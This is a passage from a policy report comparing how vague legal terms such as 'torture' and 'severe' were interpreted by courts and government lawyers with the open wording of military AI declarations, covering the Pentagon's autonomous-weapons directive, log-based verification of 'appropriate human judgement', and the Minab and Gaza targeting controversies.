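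National courts can sometimes give committee findings the legal force they otherwise lack. In 2014 another UN committee found that Spain had failed to protect the daughter of Ángela González Carreño, whose violent former husband killed the girl during a visit. The government refused to pay compensation until 2018, when Spain's Supreme Court ordered it to pay €600,000.

### How the European Court widened "torture"

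Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment without defining them. In 1949, during drafting, a British delegate named Cocks proposed a more precise text. It would have banned beatings, forced drugging and imprisonment with "an excess of light, darkness, noise, or silence" that caused mental suffering. He withdrew the proposal because other delegates thought the general words already covered these acts.

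In 1971 British security forces in Northern Ireland used five techniques on fourteen detainees. They hooded the men, played a loud hissing noise, withheld sleep and food, and forced them to stand against a wall in a painful position. Two of the men spent totals of 23 and 29 hours at the wall. *Ireland v UK revision*, a 2018 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, reproduces the original findings. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases first, unanimously called the techniques torture, and Britain did not contest this before the Court. Yet in 1978 the Court found the techniques inhuman and degrading but decided, by 13 votes to 4, that they did not cause suffering intense enough to be torture.

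Britain had breached Article 3 on either view, so the vague boundary affected the stigma more than the legality. In 1977 Britain had promised the Court that it would never reintroduce the five techniques. That promise was much more precise than Article 3, because an observer can see a hood without judging how much the prisoner is suffering. British soldiers still hooded prisoners in Iraq in 2003. One of them, Baha Mousa, died, and a public inquiry found that the army had largely forgotten the ban.

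The European Court of Human Rights reconsidered the meaning of torture in 1999, in *Selmouni v. France*. French police had beaten Ahmed Selmouni over several days in 1991, urinated on him and threatened him with a blowlamp. France cited the 1978 judgment to argue that this was not torture. The Court replied that acts it had once classed as inhuman "could be classified differently in future", because the convention was a "living instrument" and standards were rising. It borrowed the phrase "severe pain or suffering" from the UN Convention against Torture, held that severity depends on the circumstances, and found that France had tortured him. It did not decide whether the five techniques would now count as torture.

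*New Court, New Thresholds, New Obligations* (Yildiz, 2023) shows that later judgments went further. In 1981 the Commission dismissed a complaint about severe overcrowding in a British psychiatric hospital. Twenty years later, the Court found that Greece had violated Article 3 by holding a man in an overcrowded cell without a bed. In 2010 it ruled that German police had treated a kidnapper inhumanly by threatening him with pain, even though they hoped to save a child's life.

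Yildiz attributes the change largely to the Court itself. According to *Between Forbearance and Audacity*, the book that contains this chapter, the judges limited the ban in the early decades to appease governments. A reformed Court replaced the old one in 1998 and felt less need to compromise. Yildiz warns that the trend can slow or reverse.

The higher standard came too late to help the fourteen men, and in 2018 the Court refused to revise its judgment. The UK Supreme Court's *In the matter of an application by Margaret McQuillan for Judicial Review* (2021) noted that there was no evidence that anyone responsible had ever faced criminal charges. RTÉ (2021) reported that the judges thought the treatment would probably count as torture by the standards of 2021.

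### How American lawyers narrowed "severe"

When the United States ratified the UN Convention against Torture in 1994, it attached a statement that mental suffering could amount to torture only if it was "prolonged mental harm" from one of four listed causes, such as a threat of imminent death. Officials had told the Senate that criminal law required a clearer definition. The statement made the ban more precise but also narrower, because hours of terror that left no lasting harm could fall outside it.

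In August 2002, as the government was interrogating suspected members of al-Qaeda, Justice Department lawyers narrowed the ban on torture much further. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002) interpreted "severe" pain using laws on emergency health benefits, which list severe pain among the symptoms of a condition that could endanger an organ or a bodily function if untreated. The lawyers concluded that physical torture must cause pain as intense as that of "organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death".

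*Standards of Conduct for Interrogation*, a 2002 memo from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, also used the European Court's 1978 judgment as evidence that harsh techniques could fall short of torture. Its discussion of the Court did not mention the 1999 judgment in *Selmouni*. On the day it issued the memo, the office also approved waterboarding and other techniques for use on one prisoner.

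Somebody leaked the memorandum in June 2004, soon after the public learned that American soldiers had abused prisoners in Iraq. The government withdrew it that month under domestic and international pressure, according to an account from Oxford University Press. In December, the Office of Legal Counsel published a replacement, *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2004), which rejected the comparison with organ failure and pointed out that the health laws did not define severe pain.

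But in a footnote to the replacement, the office said that it had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe any of their conclusions would change. It had made the definition stricter without withdrawing approval for any technique. An executive order in 2009 and a law in 2015 eventually restricted interrogators to methods listed in the army's field manual, which left them much less discretion than even a better definition of "severe" would have.

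The European judges and the American lawyers interpreted similar words, but the judges sat on an independent court in Strasbourg that heard from the victim and published its reasons. The lawyers in Washington advised in secret on methods that their own government wanted to use, and nobody argued the other side. The Convention against Torture has its own UN committee, but the United States never accepted the committee's power to hear complaints from individuals.

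### The margin of appreciation

The European Court sometimes lets governments interpret part of an open term, within limits the court sets. Lawyers call this latitude the margin of appreciation. The best-known case concerns *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a Danish book for schoolchildren with a section on sex. Richard Handyside published it in Britain in 1971, and the authorities seized and destroyed copies as obscene. Under the convention, a state may restrict free expression where necessary for "the protection of morals".

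In 1976 the Court found no violation. It reasoned that Europeans had no common view of morals and that national authorities were better placed to judge what their own societies required, but it kept the final decision for itself. The Court can give governments less room where European countries agree more closely, and it gives them none over torture because that ban is absolute.

Critics think the doctrine excuses weak protection. Teenagers in Copenhagen could read a book that London courts had ordered the police to destroy, although the same convention applied in both cities. The legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti argued in 1999 that deference is especially dangerous for minorities, because the Court may defer to the same national majorities that restrict their rights. In a separate opinion in 1997, Jan De Meyer, one of the Court's judges, called for it to abandon the doctrine.

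Russia's position in the autonomous weapons talks is that states should choose the "specific forms and methods" of human control. This would give governments a margin of appreciation without a court to supervise it.

### Which conditions mattered

The table compares the institutions behind these histories with those behind the military AI texts.

| Condition | Economic and social covenant | European Convention | UN torture ban in the US, 2002 | Military AI texts |
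|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent interpreter | Committee | Court | UN committee, which did not see the secret advice | None |
| Regular state reports | Yes | No | Yes | No firm duty |
| Complaints by affected people | Since 2013, in some states | Yes | No | None |
| Domestic courts | In some countries | Yes | Little role | Only under other law |
| Public facts | Reports and complaints | Evidence in each case | Few before the leak | Few |

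The European Court raised its standards without regular state reports, and the UN committee developed the minimum core before it could hear complaints. Both were independent and knew a good deal about what governments had done. These two conditions seem most important, although there are too few cases to prove it. Domestic courts mattered more for turning an interpretation into a remedy.

Institutions may also get too much credit. Most of the European governments that accepted a human rights court were democracies already inclined to respect its judgments. Public attitudes towards police violence were changing as well, so the judges may have followed opinion as much as they led it.

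The follow-up summits on military AI do not play the same role. Each REAIM summit produced a new text for a different group of endorsers, and none decided whether a particular army's practice was "appropriate". The General Assembly's informal exchanges let governments discuss their views, but nobody there has the authority to find that a government falls short.

Exchanges of national policies come closer to the reports that states submit under the covenant. Such exchanges could show which practices are common and reveal when a government does much less than others. However, governments have a reason to be lenient when they read one another's policies, because their own will be read too. The covenant's reports became a source of firm interpretation only after independent experts took over reviewing them from government delegates.

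Affected people would find it much harder to complain about military AI than about police violence. Selmouni knew who had beaten him and had medical certificates documenting his injuries. A survivor of an air strike cannot see whether a program recommended the target or how long an officer spent checking it. Courts can examine some strikes under other law, as the European Court did in 2021 when it reviewed Germany's investigation of a 2009 air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan. But that case concerned the right to life, and a similar case about an AI system would not require judges to interpret "appropriate human judgement".

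Governments could supply some of the missing conditions without a new treaty. The Economic and Social Council created its committee by resolution, and the General Assembly could set up an expert panel on military AI by majority vote. To avoid needing access to military secrets, the panel could start with hypothetical cases, such as an officer who approves forty recommended targets in an hour. It could also follow the reasoning behind the minimum core by presuming that such quick approval is inadequate unless a government shows otherwise. A binding CCW protocol could go further and require annual reports, as the convention's amended protocol on landmines does.

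Military powers would probably ignore such a panel or oppose it. Turkey joined the consensus on the GGE's text while recording its own narrow reading, and an independent interpreter could reject that reading. The covenant's parties accepted its open terms before the committee existed, but governments negotiating today know that such committees can give a vague phrase a specific meaning. Some may accept "appropriate" only because nobody else has the power to interpret it.

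Another obstacle is that interpretation can take decades. The committee published its general comment 24 years after the General Assembly adopted the covenant, and the European Court decided *Selmouni* 21 years after its 1978 judgment. In the example with five states, a vague rule could not catch up within ten years if clarification took more than four. Armies could adopt and replace several generations of AI systems while waiting for an interpretation.

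## What states do after endorsing, and what can be checked

No outside body has yet interpreted the military AI declarations, so what they mean in practice depends on the rules defence ministries write for their own forces. Several governments have published such rules, which are far more detailed than the declarations. But many of the best-known rules were written before the declarations, so they cannot be a result of them.

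### What endorsing states have published

In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) looked for signs that governments apply their principles when they buy AI. Working at SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, they reviewed public statements, policy documents and research, held a closed workshop and interviewed procurement officials. They examined Ukraine, the United States and the United Kingdom in detail and concluded that it "remains difficult to establish" how these states implement their commitments.

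They also compared nine sets of principles issued between 2019 and 2025 by four governments, the European Parliament, NATO and three international gatherings. Eight of the nine include reliability and traceability. Only three list the human role as a separate principle, and the French, American and British national principles are not among them. Under the American principles, personnel should still "exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care", which they presumably counted under responsibility.

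The dates matter more than the counts. France issued its principles in 2019, the United States in 2020 and the United Kingdom in 2022, all before the first REAIM summit. The Pentagon reissued its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023, three weeks before the United States announced its Declaration. All three governments were largely endorsing what they had already decided to do. Of the four national documents, only Japan's guideline of June 2025 came after the declarations, and Japan might have written it without them.

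The British defence ministry has published much about its procedures. In November 2024 it issued a directive covering every defence project that includes AI, and each of its commands then appointed a senior officer for responsible AI. A year later the ministry began a pilot scheme to test AI models for performance, reliability, robustness and security. These steps came after Britain endorsed the REAIM texts, but Goussac and Boulanin trace them to British strategy papers, the first from 2022. Britain also adopted a faster procurement model in 2024, with a three-year limit for digital programmes, but did not explain how its commitments on responsible AI fit into it.

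Ukraine has less time to follow procedures. Brave1, a state body, runs an online market of more than 1,000 products, from which military units can buy directly. Products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review first, but few details of it are public. In 2024 the ministry responsible for digital policy said it did not intend to propose any regulation of AI in defence.

A wider group of states gave UNIDIR a more hopeful account. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations held in 2025 in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. States in every region reported "tangible progress" since 2024, including new national strategies and better practice in procurement and legal review. Afina attributes some of this progress to the regional dialogue itself. That may be right, but the governments were reporting on their own progress at meetings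 that REAIM's hosts had convened, and two of those hosts, South Korea and Spain, paid for the study. Any effect of dialogue is also separate from the effect of endorsement, since a government could have learned just as much by attending without endorsing anything.

No study isolates the effect of endorsement. Participants in the UNIDIR consultations ranked safeguards for buying AI, but the results are grouped by region and type of system, not by whether a state had endorsed a text. The SIPRI comparison covers nine documents, none of them from China, Russia or Israel, so it cannot show whether endorsers do more than states that stay out. A useful study would check whether defence ministries in endorsing states adopted legal review procedures and testing rules sooner than those in similar states that had not endorsed. It could start with the states that joined the US-led Declaration but not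 the Pathways.

Procurement requires precision, because an engineer cannot build a targeting program to be "appropriate". An official eventually has to put an error rate or a test requirement into a contract. Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. If states do not publish these, the only precise version of an international commitment may be in a commercial document that no other government can read.

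### "Appropriate levels of human judgment" at the Pentagon

The best-documented national rule is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The glossary defines 17 terms, including "operator" and "failure", but not this phrase. Because the requirement applies to design, a weapon can meet it by allowing judgment even if its users exercise very little, although a separate rule requires users to act with "appropriate care".

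What the directive adds is a procedure. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces put it into service. On each occasion they have seven points to verify. Among other things, they check that:

- the weapon completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks an operator;
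- testing has covered, or will cover, realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon, in a preliminary way at first and fully before it enters service.

Before a weapon enters service, the officials also check that trained operators can readily understand its controls and switch off its functions. Later software changes require new tests, and a substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the operating environment requires a new senior review.

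This procedure specifies who must decide, which weapons they must consider, when they must do so, and what they must review first. The declarations leave most of that open. The procedure does not define how much human judgement is enough, but an American auditor with the right clearance could check whether the three officials had signed.

The directive treats the two armies described at the start of the report differently, though it forbids neither practice. If an operator approves each target, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If a commander approves a mission against armoured vehicles in general, the weapon is autonomous, because the directive does not count a class of target as a target an operator has selected. The weapon then needs senior review unless an exemption applies.

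The exemptions are fairly wide. They cover supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming missiles and other objects, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The line between autonomous and semi-autonomous also depends partly on how the Pentagon intends to use a weapon. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), American forces have fielded some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they could act fully autonomously, and only policy keeps them in that category. The chair of the Geneva talks ruled out this approach in September 2026 when he based the GGE's definition on capability instead of intended purpose.

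Outsiders know little about how often the review happens. The Pentagon once said that no weapon had been required to undergo it. Breaking Defense pointed out in 2023 that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that officials had waived the review for any that did. Later official statements were more ambiguous.

Unclear wording can lead people to restrain themselves more than a rule requires. Lawfare reported that the scope and purpose of the review in the Pentagon's original directive on autonomous weapons were so unclear that some Pentagon leaders treated it as a barrier to developing such weapons at all. The Pentagon rewrote the directive in 2023 partly to correct this, so in this case greater precision made autonomous weapons easier to develop.

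American officials still describe the rule in ways that do not match its text. In June 2026 one said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which analyzed the 2012 version, had already explained that Pentagon policy did not use the phrase or ban autonomous weapons. If "in the loop" means approving each target, the official described a much stricter policy than the one in force.

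The directive is now under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update it and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* noted that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, or whether the updated directive will keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

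The memorandum also bears on the Geneva talks. In it, President Trump ordered that national security AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defined all four words. He defined reliability, for example, as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". If the Washington Post's sources are right that American delegates helped to cut "reliable" from the GGE's text three months later, the delegates probably did not think the word too obscure to use. The memorandum also accused competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for "appropriate human oversight", an accusation that is easy to make and to deny.

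Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver of the directive within 30 days, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that a later bill, which a Senate committee approved in June 2026, stresses human judgement while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS found that it does not specify what that involves. Putting the phrase into a statute would stop a president from deleting it alone, but would not make it clearer. The bill also requires reports to Congress on incidents and safety tests, which are much easier to check.

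### Two hundred engagements

Better evidence cannot make up for vague wording. Suppose an army keeps a complete and accurate log of 200 engagements by its autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and an inspector may read every entry. In 150 of the engagements, an operator confirmed the particular target. In the other 50, a commander had approved only the mission, and the weapon found and struck the target on its own.

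If the rule requires a person to confirm each target, the inspector counts 50 breaches, a quarter of the total. If the rule requires appropriate human judgement, the count depends on what the judgement has to be about. Inspectors who agree on the facts in the log will find no breaches if they think approving a mission is enough, and 50 if they think the judgement must concern each target.

That is the ambiguity of "judgement", and the vagueness of "appropriate" makes breaches even harder to count. Suppose the log also shows that the operator took less than ten seconds in 30 of the 150 confirmed engagements. An inspector who considers this too quick to count as judgement now finds 80 breaches. Another might draw the line at five seconds or at thirty and get a different total.

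Poor records cause a different kind of uncertainty. Suppose 40 of the 200 entries are missing, and the other 160 show 120 confirmed targets and 40 with only mission approval. Under the precise rule, the inspector knows there were between 40 and 80 breaches. If the army then finds the missing entries, the inspector can give an exact number, such as 50. Under the vague rule, finding them does not narrow the range, because the parties disagree about what the rule means, which the entries don't record.

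The parties could end that disagreement without amending the text by agreeing on a statement of whether judgement must concern each target. Every inspector would then get the same count from the log. A government that wants to keep both readings available has good reason to avoid such a statement.

### Problems that precise wording would not solve

Defenders of open wording can fairly reply that it is unrealistic to expect a complete and honest log. Even the strictest rule on targeting software would be hard to verify, for at least three reasons unrelated to vague wording.

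Secrecy is the first obstacle to checking compliance. From a log of engagements, a rival would learn how an army's sensors work, how quickly it reacts and which targets it tends to miss. Governments have good military reasons to hide such information, and companies have commercial ones. Turkey would have been just as firm in Geneva about keeping its source code and training data secret if the GGE's text had contained exact limits.

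Software can also change after inspection. An inspector who counts bombers at an air base can assume that the base will not acquire new ones overnight, but a software update can change what a drone attacks without altering its appearance. Representatives of the defence companies Palantir and Anduril told a British parliamentary committee that their industry's product timelines are weeks or months. In Ukraine, an advance in AI can lose its value within months as the enemy adapts. A review of a system may therefore be out of date within months.

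The law on weapons reviews is unclear on this. Additional Protocol I requires reviews only of "new" weapons, and Goussac and Boulanin point out that it does not define the word. A retrained model in an old missile may or may not count as new. The vague wording makes the technical problem worse, and drafters could improve it by specifying which changes require a review, such as any update that alters how a weapon recognises or chooses targets.

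Some records are never made. Communications fail in combat, weapons destroy themselves on impact, and an operator under fire may not type in a reason for each decision. Since even an honest army would have gaps in its records, a dishonest one could delete entries and blame jamming.

These difficulties weaken the case for precise wording less than they appear to. Inspectors would catch some breaches of a precise rule and miss others, as with most rules. Under the vague rule, even an inspector who overcame all three difficulties would have nothing definite to report. Drafters should therefore be precise where somebody can check compliance.

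### Duties that others could check

Several duties would leave evidence of compliance without revealing how a weapon works. The table lists four, two of which resemble measures that Congress has adopted or is considering.

| Duty | What a state could disclose | What it could keep secret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal review before first use | Date, type of weapon and the office that signed | The legal opinion and test results | The review may be superficial |
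| Retained logs | Share of engagements with a complete record | Targets, sensors and tactics | The state's own auditor does the counting |
| Incident reports | Date, place, civilian harm and whether software recommended the target | How the software reached its recommendation | Commanders may fail to report |
| Notice of waivers | Number, reasons and duration | The names of weapons | A state may reclassify a weapon so that it needs no waiver |

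Each duty concerns an act that either happened or did not. If a government had promised to review every autonomous weapon before first use and was asked about a particular weapon, it could not reply that its practice was appropriate in context. It could refuse to answer, but other governments and its own legislators would notice.

The drafters could also attach consequences to missing records. If a missing record counted as an unconfirmed engagement, the army in the example would have to report 80 breaches instead of hoping that readers assumed 40, which would give it a reason to protect its records. The minimum core in economic and social rights shifts the burden of proof in the same way.

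To account for software updates, a state could deposit with a trusted third party a digital fingerprint of each version its lawyers review. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the software, and it changes if anyone alters the software. It doesn't reveal how the program works, but an auditor could use it to check whether lawyers had reviewed the version installed in a weapon. The auditor would need access to the weapon, and the check would not show whether the review was any good.

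Much of this checking would have to happen inside each state, because no army will open its targeting records to a rival. Legislators, courts and auditors with security clearance can see records that foreign inspectors cannot. The American rule on waivers relies on this kind of domestic oversight. Such verification is modest, and it depends on a legislature that is able and willing to ask questions, which several of the largest military powers lack.

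A state could perform all four duties and still let its weapons choose targets with hardly any human involvement. Some authoritarian governments may have treated the Paris Principles in much the same way. Records of review dates are useful mainly because they give investigators a place to start when something goes wrong.

### A school in Iran and a list of names in Gaza

Early in the 2026 American war with Iran, the United States mistakenly struck a girls' school in Minab that its data had labelled as a military facility. NOTUS reported that the data was apparently out of date, and that Anthropic's model Claude had reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the campaign. In September, critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate,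 critics warn*).

A thousand attacks in a day comes to one every 86 seconds. That rate is alarming, but it is weak evidence of how carefully anyone checked a given target, because many teams work in parallel and military planners prepare some targets long before a war. The reporting also does not establish that an AI system recommended the school. An old database entry could have misled a human analyst working with a paper map.

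Missing facts were therefore the first obstacle to accountability. To judge the strike, an investigator would need to know when somebody last updated the entry, whether software put the school on a list, who approved the attack and what that person looked at. A duty to keep logs and report incidents would have helped establish all of these facts under any definition of human judgement.

The second obstacle was a lack of jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it there. The American military justice system and Congress could still examine the strike, but both belong to the state whose conduct is in question.

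The wording of the declarations would have mattered only once those obstacles had been overcome. If the records showed that an officer had approved the school as a target after a routine look at the outdated entry, the United States could say that the officer exercised appropriate judgement and was misled. If a rule had required analysts to reconfirm the use of every building within 30 days of an attack, the old entry would have been a breach whatever the officer thought.

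Governments that prefer open declarations can reasonably reply that IHL binds them whatever a declaration says. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and a school in ordinary use is not a military target. A commander could not defend bombing one by citing vague wording in a text from The Hague or Seoul. On this view, the declarations add good practice to binding law, so their vagueness does not weaken that law.

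The answer is right about the law's authority but leaves two difficulties. First, "feasible" is also an open term. Courts and military manuals have given it some content, but they have had little chance to apply it to an officer who relies on software. Second, IHL mostly judges attacks, while the declarations also cover testing, training and record-keeping. Those activities produce the evidence a court would need to apply IHL, so a vague commitment to keep records can make the law harder to enforce, even though IHL is binding.

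The dispute over Israel's targeting in Gaza differed because insiders supplied some of the facts. Goussac and Boulanin write that Israel relied extensively on AI there, and cite a 2024 press report that it had used AI to identify 37,000 Hamas targets. One intelligence officer interviewed for that report said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and added nothing except a stamp of approval. The Israeli military replied that the system was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

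If the officer's account is accurate, even the precise rule from the example would not have been breached, because it required only that a person confirm each target, and a person did. A stricter rule would have to describe the check itself, such as by requiring a second source of intelligence that the software had not used. Investigators could look for that source in the file, but they could not look up how well an officer had thought about a target.

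Jurisdiction was also less of an obstacle in Gaza than in Iran. The International Criminal Court claims jurisdiction over crimes committed in Gaza because Palestine has joined the court, although Israel rejects the claim. In November 2024 the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, but the case centres on the denial of food and other essentials to civilians, not on targeting software. To bring a case about the software, prosecutors would need records of what it recommended and what officers then did, and Israel holds those records.
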